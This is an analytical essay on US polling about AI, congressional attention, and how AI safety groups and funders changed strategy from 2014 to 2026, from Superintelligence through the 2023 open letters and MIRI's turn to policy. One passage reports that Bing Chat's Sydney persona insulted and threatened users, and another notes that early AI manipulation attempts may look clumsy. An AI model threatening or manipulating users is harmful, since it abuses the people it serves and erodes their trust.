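The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has the longest consistent series. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI "in daily life" leaves them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or as much one as the other. The 2021 wording was slightly different and referred to AI computer programs. The latest round had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

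| When Pew asked | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew's second survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when more than a million people had already tried it. Concern was almost unchanged from a year earlier, so the launch alone evidently did not raise public concern. Concern rose by 14 points over the next seven and a half months, which included the commercial race, GPT-4 and the first prominent warnings about extinction. Pew's surveys were too far apart to show which of these mattered most.

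Since then the figure has stayed within two points of 52 per cent, although AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. It had still changed little when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, even though Americans were using chatbots more than ever. The question may no longer measure changes in concern, because someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is very worried now would give the same answer both times.

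Pew's 52 per cent is also poor evidence of public concern about catastrophe, or of support for action against extinction. A respondent who thinks of AI "in daily life" is more likely to have work, school or customer service in mind than the end of humanity. Jobs are a growing part of the worry. In June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024.

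Respondents to these questions also don't have to weigh AI against other issues. Pollsters can find out how highly voters rank it by asking them to name the country's most important problem, or to choose from a list that also includes prices, health care and immigration. Voters who put AI first have to rank other issues lower, which they don't have to do when they only say that AI concerns them. Politicians have good reason to care more about this ranking than about stated concern, because even a large majority worried about AI may have little influence on an election if few of its members rank it highly.

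### Attention in legislatures

Legislators' time is limited, so how they spend it is some guide to their priorities. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), 5 witnesses appeared at hearings on AI in the United States Congress in 2017 and 18 in 2022. The number jumped to 131 in 2023 and was still 102 in 2025. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was about sevenfold, close to the growth in news articles after ChatGPT's launch.

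Legislatures paid increasing attention to AI even after the first burst of publicity. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times as many as in 2016. Pew's measure of Americans' concern about AI did not rise between 2023 and 2024. Legislators may keep discussing a subject after public opinion has levelled off because bills, budgets and committees take time.

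The hearings in Congress covered much more than the dangers of AI. General AI governance drew the most witnesses between 2017 and 2025, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. Between the Congress of 2017 and 2018 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses grew from 13 to 37 per cent, and the share from the category that includes non-profit organisations grew from 26 to 38 per cent, while the government and academic shares fell. Companies and the non-profit category therefore each supplied just under 40 of the 102 witnesses in 2025, so AI companies gained at least as much from the extra hearings as the groups warning about their products did.

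## What AI safety organisations changed after AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3

AI safety organisations changed considerably before ChatGPT. Between 2014 and 2021, the field gained its first large donors and a network of policy researchers. In the same period, MIRI started and then abandoned an ambitious research project, and a group of researchers left OpenAI to start a competing company. Little of this involved appeals to the public. The first burst of activity began more than a year before AlphaGo's match and did not follow any comparable landmark.

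### The wave of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Few organisations worked on the problem. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

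The book reported no new technical result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky describes the book and its reception as his "most dramatic update" on the subject.

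Karnofsky had known the arguments since 2007 and had published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. He felt unqualified to judge the technical questions, so he relied on expert opinion, and few experts endorsed MIRI's views. He assumed that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Many of their colleagues had no particular objection, but were uninterested in the subject or feared looking unserious. Critics of *Superintelligence* did not raise the strong objections he had expected either. He therefore changed his mind mostly because of what he learned about experts. Technical progress played a smaller part, as the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning made him less confident that future AI would consist of passive tools.

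A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 reinforced the change. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, organised it and kept journalists out so that researchers could speak candidly (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). On 11 January, FLI published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 people signed early, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The letter cited steady progress in AI as a reason to start the research, but did not single out any one system.

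Four days after the letter, Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, pledged $10 million for such research, five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and FHI. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI used the gift and money from Open Philanthropy to fund 37 projects, and set aside a further $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

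These events fit neither the evidence hypothesis nor the attention hypothesis very well. No technical surprise prompted them. The letter did get publicity, and *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage in outlets from the BBC to the Financial Times. But Musk had heard the researchers in a closed meeting before that coverage began, and Karnofsky gave most weight to specialists' reactions. Respected experts had shown that they took the problem seriously, which mattered to donors who could not check the arguments themselves.

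### AlphaGo and the plans of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy published its estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years on 6 May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo's match ended. The match had little to do with the estimate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave AlphaGo as one of four examples of recent progress, alongside image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks. He called it "debatable" whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

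Karnofsky's estimate relied more on detailed discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on a survey of leading researchers, most of whom he thought had answered without much thought. The three, with a few others, tried to list the kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not. The list did not seem especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, their views suggested a probability of 10 per cent or more. Karnofsky had already changed his mind about timelines during 2015, so the AlphaGo match in March 2016 cannot have been the original cause.

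Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would have worked on AI risk without the estimate, but with lower priority. In 2016 the foundation gave AI a larger share of its senior staff's time than its other causes. Staff asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, spoke to 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. The foundation planned to fund technical research, policy analysis and fellowships, but did not want a publicity drive. Karnofsky thought that raising the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, and feared that raising it further would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile.

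MIRI is the best-documented case of an organisation that responded to AlphaGo. During the match, a contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach now that neural networks were doing so well. By August 2016 MIRI had added a research agenda on advanced machine-learning systems to its older theoretical one. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that senior MIRI staff had come to think shorter timelines more likely, and listed AlphaGo among the reasons, along with growing investment, more scholarly interest in AGI and clearer signs that the leading laboratories could make money.

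Within months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to beating the best, using known techniques and a great deal of computing power. MIRI concluded from this that matching people in other fields might take fewer new ideas than it had thought. On average, its researchers gave only a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier.

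This led MIRI to spend less effort on broad communication, and its executive director, Nate Soares, handed much of that work to a colleague. If AGI might come soon, few important new laboratories would appear before then, so good relations with OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more. Research that could produce useful results quickly also became more attractive. MIRI kept its new exploratory work private, partly because publishing it might help others build AGI sooner. In November 2018 it made secrecy the default for its research. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about open publication (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

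AlphaGo probably accelerated this change more than it caused it. MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions, and that it had cut back its broad outreach earlier because of a 2016 research paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, had reacted more strongly to AlphaGo. In January 2016 he called its victory over Fan Hui a sign that timelines might be short, which he had never said of Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. He also saw the result as support for views he had defended years earlier. In an October 2017 essay, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI.

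*MIRI update and fundraising case* reports that MIRI's main fundraiser in 2016, after the match, raised $589,248 from 251 people, short of its $750,000 goal. Gifts at the end of the year still brought MIRI's 2016 total to about 45 per cent more than in 2015, but MIRI did not attribute the increase to AlphaGo. In 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford reported that Bostrom had started a project on what the AI safety community could do if timelines were short. That project and MIRI's new plans were both preparations for an earlier arrival of AGI, and neither required a public audience.

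### GPT-2 and the argument over publication

Machine-learning researchers usually share their code and trained models with their papers so that others can check the results. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, Shevlane describes a drawback of this custom: the field treats a model as scientific knowledge and judges it by that standard, even though anyone can download it and put it to use. OpenAI broke with the custom in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2.

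Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion was more plausible because OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demonstration while refusing researchers the full model. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model.

Staged release also had a practical weakness, because it gained a company time only if nobody else built and published the same model. Shevlane reports that an undergraduate was among those who reproduced GPT-2. OpenAI therefore depended on the restraint of people who had not agreed to its policy and often disliked it.

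The worry behind the policy predated GPT-2. Researchers were already debating malicious uses of AI in 2018, and MIRI had adopted its secrecy rule three months before GPT-2 appeared. OpenAI's decision gave that debate a well-known test case and had a lasting effect on the company. When GPT-3 was ready, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let outsiders use it through an interface. The cost of training such a large model also made it harder to copy. Some AI conferences introduced ethics rules for papers during the same period. Overall, Shevlane found only "minor successes", along with slow progress and resistance from researchers.

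In a 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's abilities. It attributed this caution to an old assumption that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, which laboratories had to prepare for by practising on weak systems. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had helped plan the release and publicly disagreed. He said that none of the decision had depended on expecting a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered an early example of the gradual deployment that the company now recommends. He feared that, under the new version of events, people would have to prove imminent danger before anyone acted on their concerns.

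Brundage had first-hand knowledge of the decision, but he was also defending his own work. By 2025, OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing models quickly. GPT-2's later record cannot show whether caution was reasonable, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew how people would use the model.

### GPT-3, Anthropic and MIRI's failed project

GPT-3 was partly a result of safety strategy, because some of the people who built it already worried about AI safety. Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, later helped lead the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he first wanted stronger language models so that he could test ways of teaching AI human preferences. After GPT-2, he came to think larger language models might be the fastest route to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but not release them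 immediately, which would give it a lead and time to work on safety. GPT-3 strongly supported his view that scale would bring new abilities, but colleagues who wanted to move more gradually could still object to the pace.

In 2021 Amodei and several other researchers who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives founded Anthropic, an AI company that said it would put safety first. GPT-3 is part of the background to that dispute, because several of the founders had worked on the model and on the research into scale behind it. But they had believed in scale before they trained GPT-3 and had known its abilities before anyone outside did, so its publication cannot have surprised them. The fact that they left after it was published does not show that they would have stayed if the model had been less impressive.

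Anthropic's founding was a much larger response than the usual account of the years before ChatGPT suggests. Experienced staff moved to the new organisation, wealthy supporters of AI safety invested in it, and career advisers in the movement recommended it to engineers. Some critics within the movement consider the founding a mistake because they believe the founders sped up the development of dangerous systems, first by enlarging OpenAI's models and then by competing with the company. Supporters expected a careful laboratory at the front of the field to set an example for the others. Both sides agree that the founders changed the field, and neither bases its case on public attention.

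MIRI changed course at about the same time. Its main project since 2017 had aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. Soares wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the project, and others explored new ideas. MIRI had no replacement plan ready.

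GPT-3 had appeared seven months earlier, and its success with ordinary training methods could have made MIRI's alternative look less promising, but MIRI did not mention the model. Soares's stated reason for the change was that the work was moving too slowly, given the difficulty of alignment and how soon AGI might arrive. GPT-3 may have affected his estimate of the time left, but MIRI had already said in December 2019, before GPT-3 appeared, that the project's concrete results were disappointing.

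### Policy work before there was an audience

Open Philanthropy funded policy expertise during these years, though few politicians were asking for it. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that the organisation made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. Staff roughly guessed what share of each grant had supported governance work.

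| Year | Grants listed | More than 90% for governance | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | AI Impacts; George Mason University |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | Yale University; Center for a New American Security |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | FHI; Wilson Center |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | Centre for the Governance of AI; scholarships; Stanford University |

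The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington aimed to give governments better-informed advice, especially about technological competition between great powers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, studied which policies might help in the long run. Scholarships and career advice prepared people for jobs in the field.

The number of grants rose sharply in 2020, but this is weak evidence of a response to GPT-3. Open Philanthropy said its spending on governance varied greatly from year to year with staff time and available opportunities, and did not mention GPT-3. CSET, the Wilson Center and the governance researchers at Oxford had all received money before GPT-3 existed.

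Open Philanthropy took inspiration from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, two American foundations funded a group of nuclear proliferation experts. One foundation's president arranged for them to present a report on the Soviet arsenal to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a law that paid for securing and dismantling the weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The example shows how much prepared experts can achieve once politicians want advice. But the foundations acted when the danger was already obvious, whereas Open Philanthropy funded AI experts years before it knew whether such a moment would come.

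It also did not know which laws to ask for. Muehlhauser called the problem "sign uncertainty", because a successful policy might turn out to have a positive or a negative effect. He illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

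expected value of the first = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

expected value of the second = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but the risk of harm still halves its value. This reasoning favours research and training over campaigns for a particular law, at least until someone finds out which laws would help. It also means that stronger evidence of danger is not enough to justify a campaign, because greater danger increases both the good a helpful law could do and the harm a bad one could do.

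### Why there was so little campaigning

The COVID-19 pandemic may have made 2020 a poor year for a campaign, since it filled the news and MIRI moved most of its operations to rural areas that March. But the pandemic cannot explain the quiet years after AlphaGo and GPT-2, and Open Philanthropy still made more governance grants in 2020 than in the previous three years combined.

The field's small size better explains the early years, when organisations with budgets of $1 million could hardly have run a national campaign. By 2020, however, MIRI was spending more than $7 million a year and still put its effort into research.

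Many people also regarded each result as narrow, or had already formed their views about AI. An observer who thought AlphaGo proved little outside board games had no reason to change plans. Karnofsky had accepted by early 2015 that alignment was a real problem, so he had less to learn from later successes. Both explanations account for weak reactions, but MIRI did shorten its timelines, partly because of AlphaGo, and responded by doing less public outreach.

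Another possibility is that receptivity was low, meaning that advocacy had little chance of changing what its audience did. AlphaGo's viewers were watching a contest, and most of GPT-3's early users were software developers looking for something to build. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the organisations barely tried to persuade the public. The limited evidence is mixed. Newspapers around the world covered the open letter of 2015, so journalists would report on AI risk when eminent scientists raised it. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 also made headlines, but it angered many of the researchers whose cooperation the company needed.

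The best-documented reason is that leading organisations did not want a campaign. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He also worried that grants to study the misuse of AI would give recipients an incentive to seek as much attention as possible. In 2020, after GPT-3's release, his foundation still had doubts about regulation. MIRI worried that being open about its own research would bring AGI closer. These objections were about how officials, journalists and rival researchers would behave, so a more capable model did not resolve them.

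## Why advocacy grew after ChatGPT and GPT-4

In 2023 officials and journalists became much more willing to hear warnings about AI, and people who had kept their fears within the field began to state them publicly. Part of the reason may be that publicity makes speaking less risky to a person's reputation. A scientist who says that AI could kill everyone will look foolish if her colleagues find the idea absurd, and she usually has to guess what they think, so she may say nothing even if she is convinced of the danger. Once newspapers discuss the subject and respected people have spoken, she can say the same thing more safely, even if she has learned nothing new about the technology.

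### The fire alarm argument

The best-known version of this idea starts from an experiment in Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire, alone or in groups of three, while white smoke came through a vent. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75 per cent of the lone students reported the smoke within four minutes, but someone had reported it in only 12 per cent of the groups by then. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even after smoke had filled the room.

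The groups should have done better than the lone students, because any one of three people could have raised the alarm. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, the probability of at least one report would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ = 0.98

The actual figure was three groups in eight, or 0.38. Psychologists attribute the gap to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody was sure what the smoke was, so each student looked at the others, saw them sitting calmly and assumed they knew it was harmless. The textbook also cites a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies, in which other people's presence did less to discourage someone from helping when the need for help was obvious. Signs of danger from AI are rarely obvious, so other people's reactions should matter a lot.

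Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment in his October 2017 essay on why AGI would have no fire alarm. He pointed out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that others know, and so on. Each person can walk out without embarrassment because everyone else understands why.

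Yudkowsky predicted that no development in AI would do the same before AGI arrived. Even inventors are bad at judging how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Most researchers know less than the leading project does, so they will notice later still. A sceptic can also explain away any single result, because the impressive tasks that machines master first are those that turn out to be easier than people thought. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 mostly taught observers that a computer could win at chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky expected that if the public did panic, the timing would be "uncorrelated with real timelines", and that a Hollywood film might be the trigger.

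He asked readers who felt too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same odds as they did and agreed on what to do about it. If acting then felt easy, they had been hesitating because of other people's opinions, and more evidence about AI would not change that.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) argued that fire alarms rarely work in the way Yudkowsky described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the subject surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thought people who do leave often do so because the alarm woke them, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority will make trouble if they stay. Societies have dealt with other risks without a decisive moment. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with a few scientists, who investigated and gradually persuaded others.

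Grace argued that embarrassment slows this process without stopping it. Each person who speaks makes it easier for the next, and a single ally can make a large difference. Evidence that does not rest on the speaker's own judgement also helps. A worried person could point to GPT-3 instead of just saying that AI seemed frightening. Grace thought that a public statement by someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a famous scientist takes responsibility for the judgement and other people can cite it instead of defending their own.

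She also questioned what the experiment had shown. Students who did not report the smoke said they had taken it for steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others. If they were sincere, other people's calm had changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to say. The same could be true of AI, in which case publicity would affect what experts think as well as what they say.

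One reader replied to Grace that the rarity of fire alarms was not reassuring. A mechanism for creating common knowledge takes a lot of resources to build, the reader argued, so a society without one for a given risk will respond late. Grace had made the related point that people design and install alarms and could do so for AI.

A gradual process can look sudden from outside. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person will act once a certain number of others have. In a group of a hundred AI researchers, for example, one might speak out alone, another after one person had, another after two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred would end up speaking. But if the researcher who needed one other person to speak first needed two instead, only the first researcher would ever speak, even though private opinion would be the same. A small push may therefore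 lead many people who were already concerned to speak out, and it is hard to tell afterwards which event caused the change.

### Whether ChatGPT was the alarm

Before ChatGPT, sounding the alarm about AI too loudly could be embarrassing, even among people who shared the worry. In April 2022, when a run of research results was shortening forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, a post on the forum of effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, called on the movement's leaders to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The author soon withdrew it. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) now opens with an apology for a "rash and ill-conceived" post, although the author still believed that the news had shortened timelines.

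Ten months later Microsoft released Bing Chat, whose hidden persona, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. In *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a writer offered to panic in public because he had no status to lose. He hoped to start a "respectability cascade", in which slightly more respected people would join him, followed by even more respected people.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern drew the opposite lesson from Sydney in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* He argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a near miss or a minor bug. A weak system's early attempts to manipulate people will look clumsy, even funny. After Microsoft patched Bing Chat and its users turned Sydney into a joke, anyone who cited its threats as a sign of danger had to argue that they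 were serious.

After ChatGPT launched, almost everyone who followed the news knew that a computer could hold a useful conversation, and knew that other people had seen it too. A civil servant could raise the subject in a meeting without first explaining that such machines existed. But the launch did not make the danger common knowledge. Pew found that Americans were hardly more concerned two weeks after the launch than they had been a year before, and leading researchers continued to disagree in public about whether AI threatened humanity.

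Yudkowsky's strict prediction therefore held, since no event produced general agreement that it was time to act. His broader expectation in 2017, that the social situation would probably stay much the same until very near the end, was less accurate. He also described leading scientists as waiting for an AI that seemed clever in conversation, and assumed that such a system would already be an AGI. Many users found ChatGPT clever in conversation, but few experts called it an AGI. By the spring of 2023, one forum commenter had concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong and the alarm had rung, but added that the concern might last only a year and leave people dismissing AI risk as "a stale 2023 problem".

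### The letters and statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's 2015 letter had asked researchers to do more work on safety, which companies could support without giving anything up. This time it asked companies to stop their most valuable projects, and none of the leading companies did.

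That September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian that the letter had still achieved more than he expected. He thought many people were anxious about AI but afraid of seeming like scaremongers, and he had wanted to make the worry respectable. He was judging his own campaign, but his explanation of how it worked resembles the one Grace gave two years earlier.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to track the specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Without such a halt, he expected everyone on Earth to die. Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House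 press briefing.

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. His warning carried authority because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the research behind deep learning. Hinton told the newspaper that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 or more years away, but no longer did.

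Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for warning about AI were mostly technical. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more as brains do because he assumed brains were better at learning. Large language models made him doubt this. He told MIT Technology Review that they have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, so their way of learning might be better. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and immediately pool the results, which people cannot do. Before ChatGPT's release, he had already been impressed that Google's PaLM, which the public could not use, could explain why a joke was funny. He also worried about the commercial race between Google and Microsoft.

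Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. His case is good evidence that technical developments can change a leading expert's mind. It also suggests why his change of mind, which came before he was willing to discuss it publicly, had no public effect while he was still at Google.

Bengio's change of mind had more to do with ChatGPT. After its release, he came to think that machines had mastered human language much earlier than he had expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought 5 to 20 years was more likely. By his own later account, he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years and had found them easy to set aside, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. ChatGPT's abilities were already familiar to specialists in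 language models, but Bengio, one of the founders of the field, says that using it changed his forecast. This suggests that famous products can inform experts as well as people outside the field.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had already signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no reasons and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. In the introduction, the center said that experts could find it difficult to voice such concerns and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many shared them.

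The statement comes closest to the alarm that Yudkowsky had said would not exist, though people wrote it deliberately to raise concern and it contained no new evidence. After it was published, politicians who mentioned extinction could cite the chief executives of the companies developing AI. The statement was less useful to anyone who wanted to stop those companies, because the executives had agreed that the risk was real while continuing to develop the technology.

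Other people turned to protest. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, had worried about AGI since reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but, like many of the new campaigners, did not act on his concern until years later. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. Its members first demonstrated that month, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels.

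### MIRI's move to communications and policy

MIRI published more about its reasons than any other organisation that turned to advocacy, and its records show the order of events. Late in 2024, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain that decision. In late 2021 Yudkowsky described humanity's position as "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some smaller research projects and debating with other people in the field. Its leaders had largely lost hope in their research and expected disaster, but for about two years they did not campaign.

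The public work began in early 2023. In February, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The TIME article followed in March. MIRI had expected little from either, and the reception surprised its staff. Many people with no technical background, hearing the argument for the first time, reacted as though extinction was a reason to stop. MIRI learned how receptive the public was partly by making its case in public.

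MIRI's January 2024 strategy update cited the unexpected strength of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the unexpected openness of the public and policymakers. The new models made some staff think it more likely that companies could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. MIRI added that machine-learning researchers had begun to take extinction seriously, and it thought Hinton's and Bengio's statements had been pivotal. As another sign of changing attitudes, the update mentioned a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests, who included MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought doomsday was.

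An example with invented numbers shows how both kinds of reason could matter. Suppose an institute gives its research a 2 per cent chance of preventing disaster and an international halt a 0.5 per cent chance. Bad technical news then lowers the chance for research to 1 per cent, and public receptivity raises the chance for a halt to 1.5 per cent. Either change alone would leave research with the better chance (1 per cent against 0.5, or 2 against 1.5), but together they give the halt the better chance (1.5 against 1). MIRI gave no such figures, but it said that its hope in technical solutions had fallen while its hope in communication had risen.

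The order of events suggests that the receptivity of the public and governments influenced the timing of MIRI's campaign more than new technical evidence did. MIRI had already lost hope in its own research by 2021, so much of its pessimism predated the campaign. The biggest change in its thinking in 2023 was about what governments might do. GPT-4 may still have added urgency, but it came out just as the public response was growing, and MIRI's account does not separate their effects.

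As part of the change, Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, replaced Nate Soares as chief executive. MIRI also hired a communications manager and set up a technical governance team, which studies how rules on AI could work in practice. The team had two members in April 2024 and planned to have five to eight by the end of the year.

New money was not why MIRI took up advocacy, though it may have contributed to advocacy elsewhere. MIRI's total spending barely grew. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020, and in late 2024 it projected $5.6 million for that year and up to $7 million for the next. It had $16 million in reserves because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and a rising stock market, and it did not know whether the donors who had supported its research would fund campaigning.

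MIRI thought its new plan, policy work, was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of was less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Officials would then have it ready if a smaller disaster alarmed them.

### Objections to campaigning

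According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 update, one colleague disagreed, believing that research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. This person thought government scientists and laboratory leaders needed rigorous technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Persuading the laboratories also seemed more promising to them than counting on much regulation within three years. MIRI continued some research and gave its governance team technical work, which only partly met the objection.

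One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Others asked whether an institute that had hired people to do mathematics could learn to lobby, and why it published on internet forums instead of in academic journals. One reply was that journals take far too long and that forum posts reach officials surprisingly often. Critics answered that unreviewed mistakes reach officials the same way. One supporter praised the change of direction but thought the tone of the TIME article was unprofessional, and hoped Yudkowsky would adopt a calmer one.

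Holly Elmore, who started organising PauseAI's American branch in 2023, met broader doubts when she asked AI safety specialists in Berkeley for advice. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls them accepting that a pause polled well but saying that voters did not care much about it. They thought extinction too "weird" for a mass movement and expected politicians to avoid it. They also said technical progress could not be stopped, and some thought it wrong to try.

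Writing in mid-2026, she replies that Americans now rank the danger from AI above abortion or guns. Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, has called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". The White House has also used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, which she cites as proof that governments can intervene.

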